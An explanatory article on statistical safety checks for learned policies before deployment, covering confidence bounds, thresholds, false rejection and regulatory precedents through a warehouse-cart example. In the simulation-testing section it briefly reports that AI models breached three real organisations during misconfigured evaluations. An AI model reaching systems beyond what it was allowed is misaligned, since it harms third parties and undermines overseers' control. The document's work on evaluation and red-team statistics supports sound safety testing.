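# Safety checks on learned policies before deployment: setting thresholds and the risk of rejecting good policies

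## What the check decides and the two ways it can be wrong

A safety check on a learned policy is a statistical test, run before deployment, of whether the policy keeps harm below an agreed limit. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, and a learned policy is one produced by training, such as a robot controller, an insulin dose calculator or a language model. The test has to rely on limited evidence. If that evidence is sufficient, the policy goes into use; otherwise, the system keeps its existing controller.

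Suppose a warehouse moves goods on self-driving carts. A hand-written controller, the baseline policy, steers them today. The operators have trained a new controller, the candidate policy, that delivers faster. Each complete delivery is a run (papers also write "episode", "trajectory" or "rollout") and has a reward and a cost. The reward measures how well the cart did its task, which here means how quickly it delivered. The cost records harm or rule-breaking, and here it is 1 if the cart came within half a metre of a person and 0 if it did not. A controller's expected cost is therefore the probability that it violates the distance rule in a run. The operators will accept violations in at most 5% of runs, a safety limit written as τ.

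Nobody can observe the violation probability itself. The operators see some number of runs, count the violations, and have to infer the rest.

### Why training under a constraint does not settle the matter

A separate check is still useful when the 5% limit was built into training. Constrained reinforcement learning builds in such a limit by searching for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within the limit. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the excess cost, and makes the penalty heavier while the measured cost is too high. This pushes the policy towards the limit but does not prove that the finished policy meets it.

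A policy trained under a cost constraint can still far exceed its budget. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) took the final policies of five standard constrained algorithms and ran each for 100 new episodes on simulated navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. On the one task that all five algorithms shared, the three with the highest reward had mean costs of 47, 48 and 52, about twice the budget. A fourth stayed under budget with a mean cost of 19, but its reward was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the top three. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but an overshoot this large is very unlikely to be noise.

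Part of the explanation is that, for gradient-based training under constraints, the theoretical guarantee covers the agent's average behaviour over the whole course of training, not the final policy (*ReLOAD*, 2023). In one of that paper's training runs, the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. An average over those phases might satisfy a constraint that neither phase satisfies alone, but *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that people deploy a single policy, not an average. Newer methods help by aiming to make the final policy converge too, but their convergence guarantees apply to long training under the assumptions of a proof and don't measure how well the policy from a particular run meets the constraints.

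The supplement to *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) shows that, with limited data, a penalised algorithm can also settle on a solution that satisfies the constraint perfectly on the training sample but violates it badly on new data. The paper's main example is an insulin calculator for type 1 diabetes, tested on a simulator of human metabolism. An algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar in its objective still often proposed dosing policies that made low blood sugar more common than the existing policy did. A very similar algorithm with a safety check did so in none of 200 trials.

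The evidence from language models is similar but weaker. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) tested Safe RLHF, which trains a model to be helpful while limiting how harmful its responses are, as scored by a learned cost model. Of the five limits they tried, Safe RLHF's models met the three loosest and exceeded the two strictest. Their own method, which adds a test on held-out data, met all five. They ran only one trial per limit, so the results show that constrained training can fail in this way but give little evidence of how often.

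### The check in four steps

The check treats the policy that comes out of training as a hypothesis and tests it.

1. **State the requirement.** The operators define the cost, set the safety limit τ, and set an error allowance δ: the largest probability they will accept that the check passes a policy that breaks the limit. For the carts, let τ be 5% and δ be 10%. How to choose such numbers is a question of its own.
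2. **Choose one candidate.** All training, tuning and comparison of policies happens here, on data that the final test will not use.
3. **Compute a confidence bound on fresh data.** From the data kept aside, the operators calculate a value that the candidate's true cost exceeds with probability at most δ.
4. **Deploy or decline.** If the bound is at or below τ, the candidate goes into use. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays.

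The third step carries the statistical weight. A common formula for the bound, which the University of Massachusetts Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* uses in its tutorial, comes from Student's t-test:

upper bound = sample mean + (sample standard deviation ÷ √m) × t

Here m is the number of fresh data points and t is a constant that grows as δ shrinks. The bound is therefore always above the measured average, and it falls toward that average as m grows. The formula assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large m.

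For costs of 0 or 1, an alternative is to use the exact upper bound, which is 1 − δ^(1/m) if the cart completes m independent runs without a violation. With δ at 10%, 44 clean runs give a bound of 5.1%, and the candidate fails. One more clean run lowers the bound to just under 5%, and the candidate passes. The simplest test for the carts is therefore to run the candidate 45 times and deploy it only if no run contains a violation.

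The last two steps provide all the protection against unsafe policies, however the operators chose the candidate, as long as they didn't use the test data to choose it. The choice still strongly affects whether any policy passes. According to the same tutorial, a candidate picked for performance alone will often be unsafe and fail.

### The requirement in symbols

Thomas and colleagues write the guarantee as

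Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is all the data the procedure uses, for both training and testing. The whole four-step procedure is a, and its output a(D) is either a policy or No Solution Found. The function g is the amount by which a policy's true cost exceeds the limit, so for the carts g is the true violation probability minus 0.05. A policy is within the limit if g is zero or less, and No Solution Found counts as zero by convention. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure does not return a policy that breaks the safety limit.

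The probability comes from the data. Whether a given controller violates the distance rule in more than 5% of runs is fixed, but another week of deliveries would have given a different D, and perhaps a different candidate and a different verdict. In the supplement to the 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues explain that if one drew many complete data sets and applied the procedure to each, at most roughly 100δ% of the outputs would be unsafe.

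Calling a policy "safe" can thus mean either that its true cost is within the limit or that it passed the check on the available evidence. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) use the second meaning when they call a policy safe, which they describe as "a statement about our belief concerning that policy given the observed data".

The cart example contains two easily confused probabilities. The 5% is the largest share of deliveries in which the controller may come too close to someone. The 10% is the largest acceptable probability that the evidence misleads the operators into passing a controller that exceeds the 5%. *SMC-ES* (2026), which synthesises control policies, uses separate symbols for the two. Its solutions guarantee, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that the probability of a scenario in which the policy breaks a safety constraint or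 earns less than a declared minimum reward is at most ε. Lowering one number does not lower the other. For example, a team could set a tiny δ and be nearly certain that a controller breaks the rule in no more than half of its runs, but a cart that broke it that often would still be dangerous.

### Two errors

The candidate's true cost is either within the limit or above it, and the check either passes the candidate or does not. This gives four cases.

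| | Check passes the candidate | Check returns No Solution Found |
|---|---|---|
| **True cost within the limit** | Correct. The probability of this outcome is the power of the test. | False rejection. Probability: 1 minus the power. |
| **True cost above the limit** | False acceptance. Probability: at most δ. | Correct. The baseline stays in use. |

A false acceptance deploys an unsafe policy, while a false rejection blocks a good one and loses the benefits it would have brought. Power is the probability that a policy truly within the limit passes. It depends on the margin, which is how far within the limit the policy is, and on how much data the test uses.

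The 45-run test for the carts can reject good controllers much more often than it passes bad ones. A controller that violates the rule in 10% of runs has less than a 1% chance of completing 45 clean runs, and one that violates it in 6% of runs has about a 6% chance. Both pass rates are within the 10% allowance. But a controller with a true violation rate of 2%, well inside the limit, passes only 40% of the time. Even a controller with a rate of 1%, a fifth of the limit, is rejected 36% of the time.

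δ also does not give the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. If 1,000 candidates go through this test, 900 with a violation rate of 6% and 100 with a rate of 1%, about 56 of the bad ones and 64 of the good ones pass. Nearly half of the deployed policies then break the limit, although the test worked as designed. The guarantee applies to each use of the procedure before the result is known. Once a policy has passed, the probability that it is safe also depends on how good the candidates were.

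### Why the standard design bounds only one of them

The formal requirement limits false acceptance but not false rejection, and a short proof by Chittepu and colleagues shows why. The procedure returns an unsafe policy only if the policy's true cost is above τ and the confidence bound is at or below τ. The true cost is then above its own confidence bound, which by construction happens with probability at most δ. No Solution Found counts as within the limit, so declining to return a policy can never break the requirement.

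A procedure that ignores the data and always returns No Solution Found therefore satisfies the requirement. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2019 supplement. They call any procedure that meets the requirement "Seldonian", and one like this "trivially Seldonian". They respond that the designer's objective should give such a procedure a low score, but the requirement itself doesn't guarantee usefulness.

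No test on a finite amount of data can keep δ small and also guarantee that every policy within the limit passes at least, say, 90% of the time. A controller with a true rate of 4.9% produces almost the same data as one with a rate of 5.1%, so a test that passes the second about 9% of the time will pass the first about 10% of the time. The operators can get a guarantee for policies at some stated margin below the limit, 1% for example, but it requires more runs.

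The lopsided design also assumes that keeping the baseline is acceptable. This is true almost by definition in the insulin example, where the constraint is that the new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than the current one does. Thomas and colleagues note that some applications require a decision other than No Solution Found, and that their formulation may not be viable there. The assumption is harder to justify when the baseline itself exceeds the limit. If the old cart controller comes too close to someone in 8% of deliveries, rejecting a candidate with a true rate of 3% sacrifices safety as well as speed, and the requirement does not account for that loss.

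### Where the procedure comes from

Probabilistic constraints are much older than learned policies. In 1959, Charnes and Cooper published work on chance-constrained programs, in which a solution must avoid a bad outcome with a stated probability. Those methods mostly require a known distribution for the uncertain quantities, and a team with a new controller and a few hundred runs does not know that distribution.

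The procedure for policies took shape in a 2015 paper on high-confidence policy improvement. Thomas and colleagues called an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy with performance below a chosen floor is at most δ. Their procedure already selected a single candidate policy, tested it once on data set aside for that purpose, and returned No Solution Found if it failed. They tried it on a grid puzzle, the standard Mountain Car control problem, and advertising data from a large company. With δ at 5%, they counted no false acceptances in two of the three settings and a rate below 0.6% in Mountain Car. So the bounds were much more cautious than δ required, which meant the test needed more data to accept a good policy. In a separate batch experiment on Mountain Car, the algorithm with the most cautious of their three bounds never changed the policy with data from 50 runs, though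 it found an improvement with 900.

The only harm that version could guard against was a drop in performance. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) let the user define harm and extended the idea from policies to machine learning in general. They named the framework after Hari Seldon, who forecasts the future of societies in probabilities in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The name fits their premise that nobody can in general guarantee that a learning algorithm will never misbehave. The 2019 version in *Science* added classification. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the framework is appealing because a user can ask directly for a probability of harm of at most 5%, where earlier methods required tuning an abstract penalty weight.

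In their 2025 work on language models, Chittepu and colleagues apply the same steps with few changes. They repeated the procedure 30 times on a small model with δ at 10%. Every candidate passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out data set. If the trials can be treated as independent, the formula from the cart example gives a true failure rate below about 7% with 90% confidence.

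## Writing the requirement and choosing its thresholds

The cart operators' requirement, with its 5% safety limit and 10% error allowance, combines several decisions, each of which affects which controllers pass. Most of these decisions depend more on knowledge of the warehouse than on statistics.

### What counts as a violation

A safety test can only limit what its cost function measures. According to UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on Seldonian algorithms, yes-or-no labels like those for the carts are enough to build a constraint. Whoever writes the requirement only has to recognise a bad outcome when it happens, without knowing which controllers cause it.

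The requirement also has to define a run. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, count a run as a violation if the constraint fails at any moment, so longer runs have more chances to fail. A controller with a 5% chance of a close pass in one delivery has a nearly 10% chance over two.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from language models. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 test prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

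The half-metre rule is a proxy. The operators want to prevent carts from hitting people, but collisions are too rare to measure in a few hundred runs, while close passes are common enough to count. Kaur notes that a stricter scoring rule that also flags borderline cases raises the measured rate and can make a harm frequent enough for a test of feasible size to be informative. But the proxy has to predict the harm. A controller that learned to pass people at 51 centimetres and full speed would satisfy the cart rule and might still cause more collisions.

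Some harms belong in the objective rather than the constraint. In the insulin example, Thomas and colleagues constrain low blood sugar because they think no gain elsewhere justifies more of it. They consider the damage from long-term high insulin levels minor by comparison and suggest leaving it in the objective, where the algorithm can trade it against better glucose control.

### Expected cost, violation probability or tail cost

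If the cost is a number, the operators also have to choose which feature of its distribution to limit. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds a cart spends within half a metre of a person. Under controller A, the cart spends one second that close in 4% of runs, and under controller B it spends ten seconds that close in 0.4% of runs.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.04 s | 0.04 s |
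| Violation probability | 4% | 0.4% |
| Mean cost in the worst 1% of runs | 1 s | 4 s |

The last row is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost over the worst share α of runs, with α here at 1%. Some authors label the same quantity by the remaining 99%. For a cost C, the formula is

CVaR = the minimum over c of [ c + E(max(0, C − c)) ÷ α ]

For controller B the minimum is at c = 0, which gives 0.04 ÷ 0.01 = 4 seconds. For controller A it is at c = 1, which gives 1 second.

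A limit on expected cost suits harms that add up, where ten small ones are about as bad as one that is ten times larger. If it matters whether the cart crosses a line at all, a limit on violation probability is better. CVaR suits cases where the worst runs matter out of proportion to their measured cost, for example if ten seconds beside a person is much worse than ten separate one-second passes.

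Tail limits are harder to test, since only the worst 10 of 1,000 runs determine the estimate of a 1% CVaR. Thomas and colleagues say standard risk-sensitive methods, which optimise measures like this one, typically don't provide practical guarantees about the policies they return. The UMass tutorial lists using CVaR confidence intervals in constraints as an open problem. A simpler substitute is to limit the probability of a violation at several levels of severity, such as 5% for any close pass and 0.5% for one longer than five seconds.

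### The conditions the limit covers

Each of these measures depends on the operating distribution, which is the set of conditions the policy meets and how often it meets them. An average over this distribution can hide a dangerous part. If 90% of deliveries go through the aisles, with close passes in 2% of them, and 10% go through the loading bay, with close passes in 30%, the overall rate is 4.8%. The controller meets the 5% limit despite the high rate in the loading bay. To prevent this, the operators can apply the limit to each zone separately.

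The US Food and Drug Administration's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) covers glucose sensors that can send readings to automated insulin dosing systems. It sets separate accuracy limits for low, middle and high glucose, so good accuracy in the middle range can't make up for bad readings at low glucose, where a wrong insulin dose is especially dangerous. The clinical data must also represent the intended users and show consistent performance for as long as the sensor is worn.

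The operating distribution includes the behaviour of other agents. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) considers robots that work alongside robots they do not control, some cautious and some reckless. The method assumes that these teammates behave the same way after data collection as during it. A requirement for the carts should therefore record which other vehicles share the floor.

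If the test conditions differ from the operating conditions, the test measures an average over the wrong conditions. Kaur shows that a clean result then puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use, unless some further assumption links the two sets of conditions. All the harm could occur in situations that the test almost never samples.

Kaur also compared two public test sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts from the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A harm rate measured on these sets is therefore not a rate for ordinary use. This difference does not make them poor tests of attacks, because they imitate attackers.

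### Several constraints at once

Most real requirements have more than one constraint. The FDA order has eleven numerical constraints for adults. Seven require a confidence bound, two cap an observed error rate at 1%, and two allow no exceptions in the study. For example, the sensor may never read below 70 mg/dL when blood glucose is above 180 mg/dL.

Extra constraints make good policies more likely to be rejected, but they do not make false acceptance more likely, as long as one candidate, chosen beforehand, must pass every test. If that candidate breaks the limit on close passes, it can be accepted only if it passes the close-pass test, and the probability of that is at most δ whatever happens in the other tests. A good policy with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing all ten.

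Each additional candidate tested is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass, so Zorzi and colleagues divide δ by the number of candidates.

Each constraint can have its own δ, as in Thomas and colleagues' formulation, so the cart operators could demand stronger evidence about collisions than about blocked aisles.

More data make it easier for a good policy to satisfy a confidence bound but harder for it to satisfy a rule that allows no exceptions. A sensor that makes a forbidden error once in 10,000 readings on average has a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 readings, but only a 37% chance of passing a test of 10,000. A zero-exception rule therefore needs a stated sample size, because otherwise developers can improve their chances of passing by testing less.

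### An absolute limit or "no worse than now"

The 5% limit is absolute. The operators could instead set a relative limit, requiring that the candidate come too close to people no more often than the current controller does. The UMass tutorial shows that the two limits need almost the same test. For each data point, the absolute version subtracts a constant from the candidate's label, and the relative version subtracts the current controller's label.

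A relative limit is defensible when the harm is unavoidable, nobody can name an acceptable rate, and the people exposed already accept the baseline. Insulin dosing is a good example because no policy is certain to avoid low blood sugar, it is hard to name one tolerable rate for all patients, and a physician has specified the initial policy.

An absolute limit is defensible when a tolerable rate is known, and necessary when the baseline is unacceptable or does not exist. If the old carts come too close in 8% of deliveries, a limit of "no worse than now" would allow a candidate that does so in 7.9%. An operator can use a relative limit to decide whether the candidate should replace the baseline, but needs an absolute limit to decide whether either controller should run at all.

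Under a strict "no worse" requirement, a candidate exactly as safe as the baseline passes only about δ of the time, so in practice the candidate has to be noticeably safer. Some teams therefore allow a small tolerance. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026), a paper on online platform launches, includes a version that counts only the harm beyond a tolerated degradation.

The declines that such a tolerance allows can add up. If the carts get a new controller every month, and each may be half a percentage point worse than the last, a 5% violation rate could reach 11% within a year. Comparing every candidate with the original controller would prevent this.

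US device regulation combines both kinds of limit. A manufacturer can show that a new glucose sensor is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but the sensor must also meet the fixed accuracy figures, so accuracy cannot drift below those figures over successive products.

### How regulators set an acceptable rate

For airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ties the acceptable probability of a failure to its severity. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these figures, each an order of magnitude:

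| Severity | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities | 10⁻⁹ |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate, which gives the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

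The cart operators can also set the limit by working backwards from the harm they will accept. Suppose the warehouse makes 180,000 deliveries a year, and one close pass in 10,000 ends in contact with a person. A violation rate of 5% means 9,000 close passes and about 0.9 contacts a year. If the operators will accept one contact a year, 5% is about right. If the true ratio is one in 1,000, the same limit allows nine contacts a year, so the operators should check their estimate of that ratio as carefully as the limit.

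The FDA's limits have the same form as the safety test described earlier. For readings below 70 mg/dL, the lower 95% confidence bound on the share within 15 mg/dL of the true value must exceed 85%, so τ is 15% and δ is 5%. For errors larger than 40 mg/dL, τ falls to 2%, which means the FDA, like the FAA, allows worse errors less often.

A manufacturer can test the FDA's figures directly on clinical data, but nobody can directly test a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, because with δ at 5% it would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Applicants rely on analysis instead. The FAA says that meeting the numbers is some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough, and it also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. A neural network has no list of parts with known failure rates to analyze, so a team that adopts 10⁻⁹ for a learned policy has no obvious way to show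 that the policy meets it.

The team therefore has to consider what evidence it can collect when it chooses the limit. By Kaur's figures, 299 independent trials without harm are enough to keep the chance of false acceptance below 5% for a harm rate of 1 in 100. A rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 trials. If the limit is far below anything the planned test can show, every candidate will fail, good or bad. This is a reason to look for more evidence or a different kind of evidence, but it doesn't make a higher rate of harm acceptable.

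### Tightening the limit or the error allowance

τ and δ deal with different kinds of uncertainty, a distinction that Belzner and Wirsing build into their requirements. More data can reduce the uncertainty about a policy, which δ covers, but not the randomness of the environment in which it runs, which τ covers.

Lowering either number makes the test harder to pass. The table shows this for the cart test that allows no violations in any run.

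| Safety limit τ | Error allowance δ | Clean runs required | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 64% | 25% |
| 5% | 5% | 59 | 55% | 17% |
| 5% | 1% | 90 | 40% | 6% |
| 2.5% | 10% | 91 | 40% | 6% |

The last two rows are practically the same test. Someone who has seen 91 clean runs can claim with 99% confidence that the rate is below 5%, or with 90% confidence that it is below 2.5%.

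Lowering τ changes which rejections are mistakes. If τ is 5%, a controller with a true violation rate of 3% is acceptable, and failing it is a false rejection. A larger test that allows a few violations could prevent this. If τ is 2.5%, the same controller is unsafe and should fail however much data is collected. Controllers that still meet the lower limit do so by a smaller margin, so they need more data to pass.

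### What each error costs

The right balance between the two errors depends on how bad each one is. Let L_a be the loss from deploying an unsafe policy, L_r the loss from withholding a safe one, and p the probability, given all the evidence, that the candidate is unsafe. Deploying has an expected loss of p × L_a, and withholding has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_r. Deploying is therefore better when

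p × L_a < (1 − p) × L_r, or equivalently p < L_r ÷ (L_r + L_a)

If wrongly deploying a policy is fifty times as bad as wrongly withholding one, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. Kaur derives the same rule in terms of odds.

If the baseline is itself dangerous, L_r includes the injuries that a safer candidate would have prevented, as well as slower deliveries. If counting those injuries lowers the loss ratio from fifty to five, the cut-off rises to about 17%.

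This rule treats all unsafe policies as equally bad, although a controller that comes too close in 6% of deliveries is far less harmful than one that does so in 60%. *Neutral Is Not Free* instead uses expected loss, the probability of harm multiplied by its average size. Suppose two launches each have a 16% chance of making things worse, and the uncertainty about each effect is normally distributed but ten times as wide for the second. The second launch then has ten times the expected loss, but a rule based only on probability would treat the two the same.

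One can also include benefits in the same sum. In *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026), stakeholders assign weights to several outcomes, and the decision to launch or roll back depends on which has the lower expected loss. The drawback is that a large enough gain can then offset any harm, which Thomas and colleagues wanted to rule out for low blood sugar.

A requirement can weigh losses and still set firm limits. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes such a rule for AI agents that act on stored memories. The agent may act only if the expected loss and the probability of a large loss are each within a limit, and the expected loss from acting is no greater than that from abstaining.

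### Why the cut-off is not δ

Setting δ to 2% does not guarantee that the rule is satisfied. The rule's cut-off applies to the probability that a policy is unsafe given that it passed, while δ limits the probability that a policy passes given that it is unsafe. Converting one into the other requires knowing the power of the test and the share of candidates that are unsafe.

Suppose δ is 5%, unsafe policies pass at the full 5%, and half of the safe ones pass. Out of 100 candidates, the expected results are:

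| | 20 candidates unsafe | 90 candidates unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policies deployed | 40 | 5 |
| Unsafe policies deployed | 1 | 4.5 |
| Probability that a candidate is unsafe and deployed | 1% | 4.5% |
| Probability that a deployed policy is unsafe | 2.4% | 47% |

The formal requirement limits the third row, which is below 5% in both cases, while the loss rule uses the fourth row. At a loss ratio of fifty, the first case's 2.4% is slightly above the loss rule's cut-off and the second case's figure is far above it, so passing the check is not enough to justify deployment in either case.

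The same arithmetic gives the δ at which a pass would be enough:

δ < power × (L_r ÷ L_a) × (share of safe candidates ÷ share of unsafe candidates)

This comes to 4% in the first case and 0.11% in the second. Both figures are optimistic because they are based on a constant power of 50%, and a smaller δ lowers the power unless the test also uses more data.

Belzner and Wirsing calculate the posterior probability directly. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every violation rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and update it after each run. For a cart controller with 45 clean runs, their formula gives a 9.4% probability that the true rate is above 5%. This is close to the δ of 10% only by coincidence, since the probability was nearly half for the earlier mix of 900 bad controllers and 100 good ones.

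The uniform prior treats 95% of candidates as unsafe, but it is less harsh than that figure suggests, because most of those candidates have very high violation rates and almost never complete 45 clean runs. The unsafe candidates that pass are mostly just over the limit. Training under a constraint may well produce many such candidates, because it pushes policies towards the limit.

δ has the advantage of requiring no prior. Thomas and colleagues considered constraining the belief that a solution is safe, but rejected the idea. They showed that when such beliefs are derived from confidence bounds, an algorithm that searches many solutions could return an unsafe one with a probability as high as δ times the number of solutions.

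The decision to deploy still depends on the posterior, so it seems best to use both. The operators can fix δ for the test and then calculate p for several plausible shares of unsafe candidates. If p is below the cut-off for all of them, the choice among these priors does not affect the decision. Otherwise the operators need better evidence about that share, such as how earlier candidates performed in use.

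### Fixing the requirement before the results

All of these choices are easy to change after seeing the results, and a small change can turn a failure into a pass. Under the cart requirement, 44 clean runs are one too few, but they pass if δ is raised to 10.5%. If the operators see one violation in 45 runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is 8.4%, and they might then decide that 9% is acceptable.

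The bound is still a valid estimate, but the guarantee no longer holds because it assumes the limit was chosen without looking at the data. If the limit always moves to just above the bound, every unsafe candidate passes.

After a failed test, someone may also suggest changing the definitions, for example by leaving out the loading bay, ignoring passes shorter than a second, or dropping a day with unusual crowds. Each change may be reasonable by itself, but if the operators can choose among five versions of the requirement after the test, a candidate that exceeds the limit in all five may have up to a 50% chance of passing at least one, even with δ at 10%.

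Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before any deployment decision. The precedent is medicine, where failures such as thalidomide led to requirements for pre-registered trials with adequate statistical power. AI developers are far from meeting this standard. In nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

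The FDA's accuracy limits are part of federal regulation, so a manufacturer cannot change them after a disappointing study. The FDA set them in 2018 in its decision on the first such device, the Dexcom G6, so only later devices have faced limits fixed in advance.

A record for the carts could fit on one page:

- **Run and violation:** one delivery from pick-up to drop-off, with a violation if any part of the cart comes within half a metre of a person.
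- **Conditions:** all shifts, with the usual forklifts and the same mix of routes as in the past three months.
- **Limits:** at most 5% of deliveries in the aisles and, separately, at most 5% in the loading bay, with δ at 10% for each.
- **Losses:** the ratio of L_a to L_r, with the reasons for it, and the assumed range for the share of unsafe candidates.
- **Test:** 45 runs in each zone with no violations, and a rule for runs that staff interrupt.
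- **Decision:** deploy if both zones pass and p is below the cut-off across the assumed range, and otherwise keep the baseline.

The operators should date the record before the first test run. If they change any line after that, they have a new requirement, which they must test on fresh data.

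## Testing the policy by running it in simulation or supervised trials

The most direct way to test a policy is to run it under conditions drawn from the operating distribution and count the violations. The cart operators can do this in a simulator, where a close pass harms nobody, or on the warehouse floor with staff ready to stop the cart. The same formulas apply to both, but a simulated test measures the violation rate in the simulator, which may differ from the real one. The operators also have to isolate the test from outside systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

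### Runs without a violation

The 45-run test for the carts follows from a general rule. A policy that violates its constraint with probability p completes n independent runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. If the test is to pass such a policy with probability at most δ, then

(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, or equivalently n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − p)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − p) is negative. Setting p to the safety limit τ also covers every worse policy, because a worse policy is less likely to finish without a failure.

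With δ at 5%, the rule gives 299 clean runs for a limit of 1%, which matches Kaur's figure, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. For small limits, n is close to 3 ÷ τ, so a limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many runs.

### Tests that allow some violations

A single violation ends the zero-failure test, even if the policy is well within the limit. To tolerate a few, the operators need an upper bound for k violations in n runs. The exact binomial bound, usually known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the rate p that solves

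Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The left side is the probability of k or fewer violations when the true rate is p. At any higher rate, the probability of a result this good would be below δ. With k = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − p)^n = δ, which is the zero-failure rule.

For the carts, with τ at 5% and δ at 10%, the bound gives these test plans:

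| Violations allowed | Runs required |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 3 | 132 |

Under all four plans, a controller whose true failure rate is above the limit has at most a 10% chance of passing. The longer plans reject fewer good controllers. One with a true failure rate of 1% passes the 132-run plan 96% of the time, compared with 64% for the 45-run plan. The operators have to choose a plan before the first run.

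The Clopper-Pearson bound is slightly too cautious because violations come in whole numbers. A controller exactly at the 5% limit has a 10.5% chance of completing 44 clean runs and a 9.9% chance of completing 45, and no plan gives exactly 10%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses an older bound that removes this excess caution by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. With this bound, a cart controller with 44 clean runs would pass in about 96% of the random draws. The drawback is that two teams with identical results can reach different verdicts.

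Many robot tests are smaller than any of these plans. According to Vincent and colleagues, robotics researchers commonly evaluate policies with fewer than 50 runs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise. With δ at 10%, even 20 runs without a violation show only that the violation rate is below 10.9%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says that estimating a single success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs.

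### Costs on a scale

Some costs are not simply 0 or 1, such as the fraction of a delivery that the cart spends too close to people. For independent costs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds whatever the shape of their distribution:

upper bound = sample mean + √( ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n )

To reduce the added term to 0.02 with δ at 5%, the operators need ln 20 ÷ (2 × 0.02²), or about 3,745 runs. Halving the term to 0.01 takes four times as many, nearly 15,000. If the cost can range from 0 to b, the added term is b times as large.

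The inequality requires this many runs because it has to hold in the worst case, where half of the costs are 0 and half are 1. It does not account for the fact that nearly all of a safe policy's costs may be zero. With pass/fail costs and no violations, the exact bound reaches 2% after only 149 runs.

The t-test formula from the tutorial uses the observed spread, but it fails when violations are rare. After 45 clean runs the sample standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0%, although a controller with a 5% violation rate would complete 45 clean runs about one time in ten. Other bounds adapt to the spread and remain valid for small samples. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues use one of these for robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). They note that Hoeffding's inequality would require a large budget of real trials.

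A bound on the mean score does not directly show how often a policy scores very low. When runs are scored on a scale, Vincent and colleagues instead bound the whole distribution of scores at once, so a user can find the largest plausible share of runs below any chosen score.

### Independent runs and reliable scores

All of these formulas assume that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a test that continues through sunset, so the lighting changes between runs. *Physical AI* adds that shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation can make robot trials correlated.

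A test can be much weaker than one with the same number of independent runs if its runs are correlated. Suppose the operators create nine warehouse layouts in a simulator and run the candidate five times on each. If the controller and simulator are both deterministic, the five repeats are identical, so the 45 runs give only nine independent results. The upper bound on the violation rate is then 22.6%, compared with 5% for 45 independent runs. Drawing a new layout for every run avoids this.

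Someone or something also has to score each run. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and found that cheaper, faster judgements tend to reveal less about the task. People can judge almost any task but are slow and expensive. Written rules cost little to apply but depend on accurate measurements, and learned judges can fail on behaviour unlike their training data.

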